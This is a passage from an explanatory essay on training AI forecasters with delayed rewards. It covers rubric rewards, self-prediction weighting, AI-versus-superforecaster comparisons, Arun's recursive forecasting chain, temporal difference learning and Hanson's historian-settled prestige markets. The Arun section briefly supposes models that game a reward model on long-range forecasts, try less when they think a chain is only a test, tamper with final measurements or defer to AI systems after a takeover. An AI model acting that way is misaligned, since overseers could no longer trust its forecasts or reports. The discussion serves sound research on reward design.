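| After learning from examples of its use | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price at the deadline | not given | 0.134 |

With PPO, the rubric accounts for most of the improvement on ForecastBench but only about a fifth on the Polymarket questions. The rest came from the summarising tool and the examples. When Chai and colleagues used PPO and the rubric without the tool, the model did slightly worse than the untrained one on Polymarket. Their main comparisons don't include the same model trained on outcomes, so they don't show that the rubric is a better reward than outcomes.

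Chai and colleagues prove that marking each stretch of work separately can reduce noise in training without changing its average direction. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that a mark equals the average final reward for work that has gone that way. A rubric that gives too much credit for citing many sources would break this assumption, and the model would learn to cite many sources. The choice is therefore between outcomes, which are noisy but right on average, and immediate ratings, which are steadier but may be consistently wrong. Developers could use outcomes to find out which rubric marks predict good forecasts, but they would then have to wait for the events to resolve.

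### Predicting one's own success

The forecasts so far have been about events outside the model, but in *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a model predict whether its own answer will succeed. They point out that ordinary training bases the reward only on the result, so it treats a lucky guess the same as a confident success.

In their method, the model first attempts a task. Before it receives any feedback, a second prompt asks it whether the attempt will count as a success, and it answers yes, no or uncertain. A program or another language model then evaluates the attempt. If the prediction was a definite yes or no and turned out to be wrong, training gives that attempt extra weight:

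adjusted loss = (1 + α × surprise) × ordinary loss.

Surprise is 1 when the model wrongly predicts whether an attempt will succeed and 0 otherwise, so an α of 1 doubles the weight of wrongly predicted attempts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. At the end of ordinary training, 34 per cent of the attempts at science questions that the model predicted would succeed were failures. With α = 0.5, 21 per cent were. Average accuracy rose from 63.0 to 65.7 per cent, but giving the extra weight to randomly chosen attempts raised it to 65.4. The method therefore seems to have improved the model's predictions of its own success much more than its ability to answer science questions. Most of that improvement didn't depend on using the predictions to assign the extra weight, since giving it to every failure reduced the 34 per cent to 25.

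They also tested the method on conversations with a simulated user, where another language model judged each reply after seeing what came next. With α = 1, correct predictions rose from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent in one of the three training set-ups. With α = 2, the model began to predict failure almost every time, which made it rarely overconfident but left its predictions nearly useless. A proper scoring rule would have penalised this, but the model gets no direct reward for accurate predictions; its predictions only determine how much weight its attempts receive.

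This is closer to forecasting a verdict than anything in FutureWorld, because the model predicts how a judge with more information will assess its work. However, the judges are programs and language models, and they return their assessments almost at once.

### How the best systems compare with expert forecasters

The models in these experiments are small and forecast less accurately than the best systems of 2026. In 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

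By July 2026 superforecasters had more or less lost their lead over AI systems. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

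ForecastBench's comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is indirect. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so a statistical adjustment accounts for the difference. *The copier line*, a forum post on how the scores work, counts only 57 resolved market questions in the human baseline. Together, these have as much weight in the overall score as the 521 questions from statistical series.

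Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to measuring improving systems against a fixed human record. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark and so has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. One superforecaster in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

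Older direct contests between bots and people gave a different result. Metaculus compared a team of its best bots with a team of expert forecasters in four quarters up to mid-2025, and the experts did better each time. The Metaculus Cup is more recent, but Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches. The best systems are probably about as accurate as the best people on well-defined questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which should be a better test.

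People choosing between plans need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

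### From events to verdicts

Some of the events in these datasets are already judgments. Turtel and colleagues mention court decisions as an example of an outcome, and a tenth of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated were about court cases and investigations. A court applies a written standard to what someone did. The same training method would work for a question such as whether the World Bank's evaluators will rate a project in the top half of their six-point scale, because that question also has a judge, a standard and a date, and a proper scoring rule can reward the forecast in the same way.

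The guard against leakage is harder to transfer because it limits how far ahead a model can be trained to forecast. Past events are safe to train on only if they resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and the model has no information about what happened between the forecast date and the outcome. For a model with a cutoff of June 2024 and a training set assembled in January 2026, the longest forecast without leakage covers about a year and a half. Such a model could not safely be trained to forecast the outcome of the 2012 Thames plan, since its training text probably describes the 2023 review. To train on longer forecasts, developers could train a new model on old text only, make forecasts now and wait ten years for the verdicts, or link several shorter forecasts.

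Hindsight verdicts are also scarcer than events. FutureWorld finds about 2,000 candidate questions a day, but a hindsight verdict requires a plan that someone carries out and later evaluates. Plans that nobody adopted never receive one, so a model gets no direct evidence of how judges would have seen them. Asking several judges about each plan would reduce the noise from their personal opinions but not the noise from luck, because they would all be judging the same outcome.

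The method also needs a resolver that reports what real people concluded. If a language model instead estimates what a panel would have thought, the reward comes from a simulated verdict, as in the shopping experiments. This mistake is easy to make because Future-as-Label already uses a language model to resolve its questions, though that model only has to determine whether something happened.

None of these four training methods uses people's retrospective judgments as the reward. Turtel and colleagues and Han and colleagues use event outcomes, Chai and colleagues use a model's scores, and Zhang and colleagues use programs and model judges. Liang and colleagues collected hindsight ratings from 200 people, but only to test advisers they had already trained on simulated customers. The closest precedent for training on real people's judgments is Geli, Kraay and Nobakht's statistical work on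 World Bank ratings.

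## Replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones

Someone who trains a model on ten-year verdicts has to wait ten years for the first reward. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, suggests a way to give rewards sooner. The trainer asks the model to predict its own next forecast, and scores that prediction when the next forecast arrives. The trainer scores only the last forecast in the chain against the real outcome.

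The proposal addresses a problem of motivation rather than ability. Suppose developers can reward a model only within a month or so of its answer. They can compare a forecast with what happened if the question resolves in that time, but otherwise they have to use a reward model's immediate rating. Arun calls a model that pursues only near-term reward a "myopic fitness-seeker". Such a model has reason to forecast next week's events accurately, but when it forecasts next year's events, it has reason only to impress the reward model.

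Arun's example is Requiem, an imaginary model from 2032 that beats the best human forecasters at one-month forecasts. When users ask about an election three months away, its reasoning is polished and thorough, but its predictions soon prove wrong, even on points that its record suggests it should have got right. Distant events are harder to predict, so it would be difficult to tell a model like this from one that is doing its best. Arun offers no evidence that current models behave this way.

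### From August to November

Instead of asking in August who will win the election, the developers ask a question each month that they can score a month later.

| Date | Question | What the answer is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What will you forecast on September 7 about your October 7 forecast of the election? | The September 7 answer |
| September 7 | What will you forecast on October 7 about the election? | The October 7 answer |
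| October 7 | Who will win the election? | The result on November 7 |

Each answer can be a single number, the probability that a particular candidate wins. The model's next forecast replaces the resolver that Turtel and colleagues use. That forecast draws on another month of news but not on the outcome, except at the last step.

### Why an honest forecast should pay

The argument works backwards from the election. In October the model scores best by reporting its honest probability, because a proper scoring rule compares its answer with the result. In September it scores best by predicting that October forecast. Suppose the model gives equal odds to the candidate doing well in the debates, which would make the October forecast 0.8, and doing badly, which would make it 0.4. Under squared error its best answer is the average, 0.6, which is also the probability that she wins, given the information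 available in September. The same reasoning applies in August, when the model predicts its September forecast.

Let Y be 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if she loses, let pₜ be the forecast at step t, and let Eₜ be the average over everything that could happen, given the information available to the model at that step. The last forecast is Eₜ[Y], and each earlier one is Eₜ[pₜ₊₁]. Averaging the next step's average gives the current step's average, so every forecast in the chain equals Eₜ[Y].

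A chain of short forecasts works only if each one predicts the probability that the next will give, not just which way it will lean. *Iterative Prediction Markets* makes a similar proposal for betting markets, in which people bet each year on whether the next year's market will lean towards yes or no, until a last market in 2030. If everyone expects next year's price to be about 0.6, a bet that it will lean towards yes is nearly certain to win, so this year's price should be close to 1 rather than 0.6.

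The argument also depends on a final step that people can trust. Arun points out that without a real outcome at the end, the model could give any answers that agreed with each other. The same would be true if someone hostile controlled the final reward. For example, a model asked whether AI systems will take over might give whatever answer it predicts those systems will reward once they are in charge. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any such loss of control.

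Later forecasters must also be able to spot earlier mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that shows which mistakes they can catch. Suppose someone asks in December whether a spacecraft will complete an orbital flight by June, and there is a test in February. The test succeeds with probability 0.6, and the flight then succeeds with probability 0.8 if the test succeeded and 0.3 if it failed. The right forecast in December is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

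If forecasters wrongly think the test has a 0.8 chance of success, their December forecast for the flight will be 0.70. By February they know how the test went, so over many such flights their February forecasts will average 0.60, which reveals the mistake. But if their mistake is to think a good test leads to a successful flight 90 per cent of the time, the December forecast and the average February forecast will both be 0.66, and only the results of the flights can reveal the error.

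More news doesn't automatically make a model's later forecasts better. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared small models that read only the latest news on a question with ones that read all the updates in order. Reading the full sequence brought no consistent improvement, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models often became worse at moving their forecasts in the same direction as the human forecasters. They tended to overreact to minor news. Each forecaster in the chain has to predict the average of the next one's forecasts, so overreactions would cancel out if they were as likely to be too high as too low, but not if they consistently leaned one way. The models tested are far weaker than the best forecasting systems of 2026.

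The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it thinks the chain is only a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models. As with random audits, they may not have to reward every answer. Finally, the model has to want the reward. Arun acknowledges that the chain won't help if training has instead taught the model to please whoever reads its answer.

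### Temporal difference learning

Arun compares the proposal with temporal difference (TD) learning, a family of methods that train a prediction on the prediction that follows it. The basic update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the prediction in the current situation s, and V(s′) is the prediction in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, r is any reward received between the two, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. For the election, s is August and s′ is September. There is no outcome yet, so r = 0. A win matters just as much whenever it comes, so γ = 1. The rule then moves the August prediction part of the way towards the September one.

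The classic account is Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). On Monday, a weather forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75 per cent. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, can then raise the prediction for similar Mondays to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.525 on Tuesday. A method that learns from outcomes would wait until Saturday, then raise or lower the prediction depending on whether it rained.

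The two methods are closely related because the error in any one prediction, z − Pₜ, is the sum of all the later changes in prediction, from Pₜ to Pₜ₊₁ and so on up to the outcome z. Sutton proves that for simple linear predictors, a TD method that passes each change back in full to all earlier predictions ends up making the same corrections as learning from outcomes. The methods differ when each change mostly affects the most recent prediction.

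A later prediction can be a better target than the outcome because it depends less on luck. In the September example, the right forecast is 0.6. The October forecast will be 0.8 or 0.4, so its average squared distance from 0.6 is 0.04. The election result will be 1 or 0, so its average squared distance is 0.24, six times as large.

Sutton also gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, then one she knows leads to defeat 90 per cent of the time. She happens to win. Learning from the outcome would make the unfamiliar position look good, whereas TD learning would correctly make it look bad. But if the second position always led to victory when the player reached it from the first, TD learning could do worse than learning from the outcome.

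Sutton simulated random walks along a row of positions with an exit at each end, and trained predictors to estimate the chance of leaving on the right. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the predictors went through each set repeatedly, learning only from the next prediction gave the smallest error, and learning only from outcomes gave the largest. When they saw each set only once, a mixture of the two did best, because learning only from the next prediction passes new information back just one step at a time.

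That delay could matter for elections. If a model learned separately about each month, the first result would correct only its October forecasts, and the correction would take two more elections to reach its August forecasts. A language model uses the same parameters for every month, so it might learn faster, but it might also wrongly apply what it learned about one month to another.

In ordinary TD learning, every forecast made during the week is about whether it will rain on Saturday. Arun's August question is about another prediction, so it is more like the method in *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2015), which trains each of a set of predictions on other predictions made later.

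Arun's scheme differs from TD learning mainly in purpose. TD learning is meant to make a predictor more capable. Arun assumes the model can already forecast well and wants to give it a reason to do so, so the developers explain the scheme to the model and hope the scheme works even before any training.

### How a small bias grows along the chain

Suppose a forecaster is slightly optimistic and gains c × p from giving the answer p, on top of its score. If the average forecast it expects at the next step is m, its expected penalty under squared error, leaving out a part it can't affect, is

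(p − m)² − cp.

This is smallest when 2(p − m) = c, so p = m + c/2. If every forecaster in the chain has the same bias, each step adds c/2. With c = 0.04, the forecast shifts by 0.02 per step, or 0.12 over six steps, so an honest forecast of 0.50 becomes 0.62.

Arun writes in a footnote that bias compounds linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. The second claim needs a qualification. With a logarithmic score, the forecaster chooses p to maximise

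m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p) + cp,

which gives p = m + cp(1 − p). The shift is largest near 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. For small c, each step multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about eᶜ. The odds therefore grow exponentially, but the probability does so only while it is small, and then levels off as it approaches 1. The table shows the August end of the chain for c = 0.04, with forecasts capped at 1.

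| Honest forecast | Squared error, 6 steps | Log score, 6 steps | Squared error, 60 steps | Log score, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For the same c, the bias grows more slowly under the logarithmic score in every row, so "exponential" doesn't mean worse here. However, a given c may not represent equally strong optimism under both scores.

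An error compounds along the chain only if it affects every step. Arun argues that if the model has too little information about elections, this limits the accuracy of the October forecast, and the earlier forecasts carry that error only once, however long the chain is.

Arun expects training to correct such a bias quickly, because each biased forecast differs from the one that follows. But a shift of 0.02 is hard to detect if forecasts typically move by 0.1 in a month for good reasons. It would take about 100 comparisons for the average shift to reach twice its standard error. Training also can't correct the bias if the developers use the chain only to get answers from an untrained model.

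### Replies, earlier versions and the missing test

One alternative, raised in a published reply to Arun, is to train on events that have already resolved, as in Future-as-Label, and to start from a model trained on old text when longer forecasts are needed. This avoids compounding bias and rewards the model soon after it answers, even when the forecast covers a long period. But a model that can tell old questions from current ones might try hard only on the old ones. Another option is to grade the reasoning with a rubric before the event resolves, as Chai and colleagues do. *OracleProto* (2026) cites a second system, Echo, whose developers also describe rewarding the process of forecasting unresolved events.

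Another reply is that the scheme may not be good for safety. A model with only short-term goals is reassuring partly because it doesn't make long-term plans, but a chain of such models could form a system that does. The chain alone doesn't bring back that danger, because it produces forecasts rather than plans, but someone could use those forecasts to choose a plan.

The basic idea predates Arun's post. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* described it in 2021 for a bet on whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Few people would lock up their money for eighty years, so traders today could instead bet on what the market price will be in five years. Traders then could bet on the price five years later, and so on until traders in 2095 bet on the actual answer.

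A commenter on *Higher-Order Forecasts*, a forum post about forecasts of other forecasts, objected that ordinary markets already let a trader who expects the price to rise buy now and sell later, without waiting for the outcome. If too few people trade for that to work, she also has little reason to trust the next market in a chain. Astral Codex Ten answered that a chain can make small disagreements with the price more profitable. Someone who thinks the true chance is 52 per cent when the price is 50 would earn only 4 per cent over five years in an ordinary market, but could double her money by betting on the range the next price will fall in. Gooen replied to the commenter that other methods would probably suit long-term questions better than a sequence of separate markets. The objection applies less to Arun's model, which has no shares to sell and gets no early reward unless someone scores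 its forecast early.

Arun reports no experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of the full scheme since. The closest is a simulation by Lee and colleagues that uses forecasts made at different times to estimate an event's true probability. The earliest forecasts vary least but are the most biased, outcomes vary most but are the least biased, and later forecasts fall in between. Later forecasts can be the best choice when there is a moderate number of similar events and the early forecasters were unsure what would happen next. But the simulation assumes how large the forecasters' errors are, so it can't show how large a language model's errors would be.

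Some evidence suggests that people can forecast well when their reward depends on other forecasters. Astral Codex Ten describes a tournament by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock on questions such as vaccination numbers, commodity prices and the weather. Some teams earned rewards for predicting other teams' forecasts and others for predicting the outcomes. The two groups did about equally well. Forecasters who weren't scored did worse than those scored on outcomes.

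That is encouraging for Arun, because the teams didn't settle on arbitrary numbers even though no outcome affected their reward. But the method relies on mostly anonymous teams of skilled people who expect each other to aim for accuracy. Copies of one model might agree much more easily on a convenient answer. As in the Foretold experiment, forecasters also gain nothing from information that others won't have. If the August model has evidence of a scandal that it predicts the September model will miss, its reward is highest if it ignores the scandal.

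### A verdict due in five years

Suppose a city adopts a flood plan in October 2026, and a panel will decide in October 2031 whether to approve of it in hindsight. If a model makes one forecast a year, the 2026 forecast predicts the 2027 forecast, and so on until the 2030 forecast predicts the panel's verdict. The model gets its first reward after one year instead of five. If only rewards within the next month affect its behavior, the chain needs 60 forecasts.

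Longer chains are more fragile, partly because of bias and partly because each forecaster may doubt that the next one will follow the scheme. Suppose the right forecast is 0.8 throughout, but each forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next one will ignore the scheme and say 0.5. The 2030 forecast is still 0.8, but the 2029 forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the 2026 forecast is 0.70. In a chain of 60 monthly forecasts, the first would be 0.50 and would contain almost no information about the plan.

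The chain also gives rewards early, but developers still can't check them against a verdict until 2031. They could speed this up by using plans of different ages. In a single year, they could compare the chain's final forecasts with verdicts on plans adopted in 2022, and check earlier links on newer plans. They would then have to assume that a plan adopted in 2026 will develop like the older ones. Sutton's board game applies here. Plans with cracked walls and high costs after two years might usually end in disapproval, but a new type of plan might have high early costs and still succeed.

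When the chain ends in a human judgment, it forecasts that judgment rather than the plan's actual effects. Suppose panels approve of 70 per cent of plans, but only 60 per cent do more good than harm. Unbiased forecasts of approval will average 0.7, and every check will confirm them, because the final score comes from the same panels. Unlike the forecaster's optimism, this overestimate doesn't grow along the chain, but more training won't remove it.

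Changes in the forecast also become harder to interpret. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in 2029, the river wall may be failing, or a critic of the plan may have joined the panel. A second chain that predicts the cost of flood damage could help distinguish these explanations. In 2026, the city would also have to settle the panel's standard and how its members are chosen, or the forecasters will also be predicting how those rules change. Arun also warns of forecasts that bring about their own outcomes and of systems that tamper with the final measurement. A panel that reads the forecasts before it votes is vulnerable to both.

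Some questions never get a final verdict. Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's later forecasts to train its earlier ones even on questions as vague as whether ChatGPT was good for English teaching. The later model would have seen more of the consequences, as later historians have when they judge earlier ones. But this removes the final verdict, which Arun considers essential. If every forecaster in the chain credits ChatGPT with gains that came from better teachers, no score will penalize the mistake.

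## Betting on the judgment of future historians

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed markets that historians would settle decades or centuries from now. Traders today would buy and sell assets that pay according to how those historians rate a scholar or a paper. The prices would provide immediate forecasts of ratings that many of the traders would not live to see.

The proposals grew out of earlier ones about betting on science. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, wanted scientists to bet on scientific questions, because academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right. *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* considers bets on more abstract questions. By the time of *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson had come to think that students, journalists and patrons care less about intellectual progress than about associating with impressive academics. But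 academics usually claim that their prestige reflects lasting contributions to knowledge. He hopes that a credible forecast of those contributions would pressure anyone who hires or funds the wrong people.

### Paying for an evaluation a century away

In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, the customers are authors who think the world has neglected their work. An author pays $20 per work, half to subsidise a market in the work's eventual rating and half for an investment that will pay the historians.

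At 3 per cent a year after inflation, the author's $10 grows to $10 × 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about $192, in a century, which would not pay for much research. But if historians evaluate only a random 1 per cent of the works, a hundred authors' fees pay for each evaluation, giving it a budget of about $19,200, which Hanson rounds to $20,000. In general, the budget is F(1 + r)ᵀ/d, where F is the fee, r the annual return, T the number of years and d the share of works that historians evaluate.

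Historians will probably also earn more a century from now, and his calculation leaves this out. The last column of the table shows the result if their pay rises 1.5 per cent a year faster than prices.

| Real return | $1 after a century | Budget per evaluation ($10 fee, 1% evaluated) | Equivalent in historians' time at today's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.70 | $2,700 | $610 |
| 3% | $19 | $19,200 | $4,300 |
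| 6% | $339 | $339,000 | $77,000 |

At 3 per cent, rising pay would cut the amount of research to less than a quarter of what the headline figure implies. The plan therefore depends heavily on the return. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* uses 7 per cent, the average return on shares in large American companies from 1871 to 2021. At that rate, $1 grows to $1 million in 204 years if it is untaxed.

Since nobody can promise a return, Hanson later suggested fixing the amount spent on each evaluation and letting the share of works evaluated vary. If an evaluation costs $20,000, a $10 fee buys a 0.14 per cent chance of one at a 1 per cent return, about a 1 per cent chance at 3 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance at 6 per cent. Authors could also pay more for a better chance. Selecting related works together would let the same money cover more works, because the historians would need to learn the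 background only once.

### Bets that count only for evaluated works

Historians evaluate only one work in 100, so Hanson makes the bets conditional: a bet on a work counts only if historians evaluate that work. As in the Foretold experiment, random selection gives forecasters a reason to be honest about every item.

A market can split each dollar into two claims, one that pays $1 if historians evaluate the paper and one that pays $1 if they don't. A trader bets only the first claim. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, a share in the paper's rating trades at 0.40, and she expects a rating of 0.60. The first claim buys 2.5 shares, so she expects $1.50 back if historians evaluate the paper. If they don't, the second claim returns her dollar. The price therefore estimates the paper's rating and doesn't depend on how likely an evaluation is.

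Therefore, unlike traders in Replication Markets, traders here have no reason to guess which papers historians will evaluate, as long as the draw is random. If historians tended to choose papers that were already famous, a price of 0.60 would be a forecast of how they would judge the paper if it became famous.

The trader is still unlikely to receive her profit. But if historians will evaluate exactly one of a hundred papers, she can use the same dollar to back a bet on each paper, since only one bet will count.

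In *Complex Impact Futures*, historians only have to say which of two projects contributed more. Hanson assumes that they pick project A over project B with probability A/(A + B), where A and B are the amounts of credit the projects deserve. Traders put money into a pool for each project, and those who backed the winner share both pools. If A deserves three times as much credit as B, historians pick it with probability 0.75. With $300 in A's pool and $100 in B's, a dollar on A returns $1.33 if A wins, and a dollar on B returns $4 if B wins. Both bets are worth $1 on average, so traders can't expect to gain by moving money, and the pools match the three-to-one ratio of credit.

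### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

Historians whose salaries are paid by long-dead authors might rate those authors' works too generously out of gratitude. *Shoulda-Listened Futures* therefore proposes that historians estimate each work's "ideal attention", meaning how much attention it should have received in a given period. The organisers first measure how much attention each submitted work actually received, using facts such as where it appeared and how often it was cited. The historians then redistribute the same total among the works, so giving one work more means giving others less.

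Suppose three papers received 60, 30 and 10 units of attention, and the historians later decide that the papers should have received 20, 30 and 50. Because the total is fixed, the historians can't raise the third paper's share without lowering the share of at least one other, so they can't give every paper a high share. The fixed total also limits how much an asset can pay.

But the average submitted work must then end with the same rating it started with. If only authors who feel neglected pay, historians can decide that some of them deserved more only by deciding that others deserved even less than they got. To find that the whole group was underrated, historians would need celebrated works in the pool as well. The same problem arises if they draw a set of related works and keep the total fixed within it, because they could never conclude that an entire field deserved more.

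The redistribution is meant to advance intellectual progress. A work deserves more attention if that attention would probably have helped the world appreciate valuable truths sooner. Historians therefore have to judge what would have happened if the work had received more attention. Even if they find that a neglected paper was correct, they still have to work out whether readers in 2026 could have used it, and whether someone else published the same idea a year later.

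The criteria differ between versions. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* suggests ranking scholars by how influential they should have been if others had chosen more fairly whom to listen to, and possibly penalizing those who were influential but wrong. It also suggests making payments depend non-linearly on rank, because the best work may be worth far more than good work. If an asset pays $1 divided by the scholar's rank, it is worth $0.10 for someone certain to come tenth. It is worth about $0.21 for someone with a 20 per cent chance of coming first and an 80 per cent chance of coming hundredth, although her most likely rank is much worse.

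### Historians who answer to later historians

*How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes shortening the wait to about 30 years. Several groups of historians, unaware of one another, would rank a paper against others of its time, and the median would become its official rank. If three groups ranked it 40th, 55th and 900th, its official rank would be 55th, so one eccentric group would have little effect on the result.

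A shorter wait of 30 years costs more because, at 3 per cent a year, $10 grows to only $24 in that time. An author would have to pay about $82 for a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 evaluation.

The historians would have a stake in the quality of their work. Hanson suggests a chance of about one in three that new historians would re-evaluate the same papers another 30 years later. Ideally, the first historians would be young enough to expect to be alive then, and a lot of money and status would depend on the result. Markets would also forecast how closely later historians would agree with each current historian, and those prices would help decide who gets the job.

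The later historians would face the same check, and so on without end, but the added cost is small. If every evaluation costs the same and the money earns 3 per cent a year, a one in three chance of re-evaluation every 30 years adds about 16 per cent to the cost of the first evaluation.

A historian in 2056 would therefore also be making a verdict forecast, about what historians will think in 2086. Unlike Arun's chain of forecasts, this one has no final outcome to check it against, so we can only hope that later historians will know more and want to correct mistakes.

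### Would posterity be fair?

One reader of *Shoulda-Listened Futures* objected that later generations admire the people whose ideas won. He suspected that an American loyalist who argued in the late 1700s against leaving Britain would get a less fair hearing today than he did then. A reply under the post was that, although biases can last a very long time, some fade, so an author still has a better chance with later generations than with her contemporaries.

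That seems plausible for biases that depend on living people, such as a professor's loyalty to former students. It is less convincing for ideas whose rejection shaped the institutions that later train the historians. Academics might also gain control of the rankings, as Hanson thinks they did with research funding. The market can't correct for any of this because traders, like Van Nostrand's forecasters, earn the most by predicting the judge's biases.

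A commenter on *Complex Impact Futures* questioned historians' competence, complaining that they place two presidents who oversaw the worst periods in American history among the top three. Another answered that presidents have limited power and that their decisions take years to have an effect. The exchange shows how hard it is to assign credit even for very well-documented lives, and there is far less evidence about most papers.

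Future historians may also have different values from ours. Hanson would let them apply their own, mainly because he thinks that is easier than asking them to reconstruct ours. But this makes a low price ambiguous. Suppose a paper describes a way to raise more cattle on less land. Traders may think its results are wrong, or they may expect people in 2126 to disapprove of eating meat. A university deciding whether to hire the author would want to know which explanation is right.

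*How To Fund Prestige Science* offers a partial remedy. Someone who wants to fund cancer research in the United States could use forecasts of how historians will rank papers within that topic, even if later generations think the topic unimportant. This avoids disagreement about how much the topic matters, though historians could still disagree with us about what counts as a good result within it.

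### Money that stays put for generations

Another reader asked whether sceptics would bet against an overrated paper if the bet took a century to settle. As with the bet on the American and Chinese economies, bettors who disagree only slightly with the price would earn little. Even if historians were certain to evaluate the paper, a 10 per cent gain would amount to about 0.1 per cent a year over a century, or 0.3 per cent a year over 30 years.

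In *Can Foundational Physics Be Saved?*, Hanson points out that investors already trade 30-year bonds and can sell them at any time. Hedge funds could hold the bets and pay researchers for information now, so researchers would not need to care about the distant future or take any financial risk. *Conquest and Liberation of Academia* adds that the bets should be made in assets such as stock index funds, so that traders would earn an ordinary return while they wait.

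These replies address the cost of locking up money but not the small reward for being right. A trader can sell early at a profit only if others come to share her view before the historians report. The markets would therefore need subsidies. Hanson expects authors to provide some of the subsidy by bidding up their own work, which would give better-informed traders a reason to bet against them.

*Can Foundational Physics Be Saved?* quotes a different objection to Hanson's earlier proposals from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who argued that most scientists are not in academia for profit and would ignore such a market. Hanson answers that a company's share price affects the prestige of the people who work there, including those who never trade. But his own experience gives her some support. *Conquest and Liberation of Academia* reports that he and others asked journals to say publicly that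 they would consider replication forecasts when choosing papers, and every journal refused. He now proposes starting in a few fields with shorter evaluation periods, so that people can see whether the prices were informative before anyone has to rely on them over a century.

If academics did take the prices seriously, they might try to game them. A commenter on *More Academic Prestige Futures* expected scientists to find out which features raise a study's price and then manipulate their data to produce those features. The reply there was that scientists already do this to get published, so the markets only need to avoid making it worse.

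### The trial that nobody seems to have run

The approach largely depends on whether historians can rate old work consistently. Hanson suggests testing this by asking several independent teams to rate papers that are one or two centuries old and seeing how well the teams agree. Repeating the exercise a decade or two later would show how far the ratings drift. *Conquest and Liberation of Academia* calls funding such rankings the "first order of business". In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, Hanson estimates that the expert analysis would cost about $5 million, for six professors over six years, and describes the whole idea as "more worth trying than known to work".

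No such trial seems to have been published, and historians have little practice in anything similar. Varnum, Hutcherson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting The Past* that few historians have made and tested explicit predictions in their research.

Moderate agreement between teams might be enough if many teams' ratings are averaged. If any two teams' ratings correlate at 0.3 and their errors are independent, the averages of two groups of ten teams would correlate at about 0.81. But teams working at the same time share many assumptions, and their agreement can't reveal a mistake they all make. Comparing their ratings with what historians wrote about the same works in 1926 would give some idea of how verdicts change over a century.

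In a small but discouraging exercise, Sempere, who ran the upvote experiment described earlier, had six researchers each spend one or two hours comparing pieces of recent research. Their estimates of relative value sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and individual researchers contradicted themselves. Historians with $20,000 to evaluate each work would have far more time and decades of consequences to examine, so they might do much better.

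Markets on the verdicts of present-day experts do exist. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran one on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade British university research. Sixteen researchers and doctoral students each had points worth £30 and traded for two weeks on the scores that 33 chemistry departments would receive, out of a maximum of 4.

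Six of the eight departments with the highest forecasts were among the eight with the highest scores. The market's forecast for Cambridge, 3.54, was exactly right. Its forecast for Liverpool was 2.85, but Liverpool came second with 3.50. This error was probably due partly to a lack of trading. The median department had four traders, and the starting prices implied a score of 2.75 for every department, so forecasts that few people had traded on stayed close to that figure.

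Jisc (2022), a British organisation that provides digital services to universities, later ran six markets on the REF ratings of 170 individual research outputs, which is closer to Hanson's markets in single papers. In both projects, the judges were assessing fairly recent work and belonged to the same generation as the traders. The projects therefore tested whether academics can predict a panel's ratings, but not whether they can predict how later generations will judge the work.

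### A future AI as the judge

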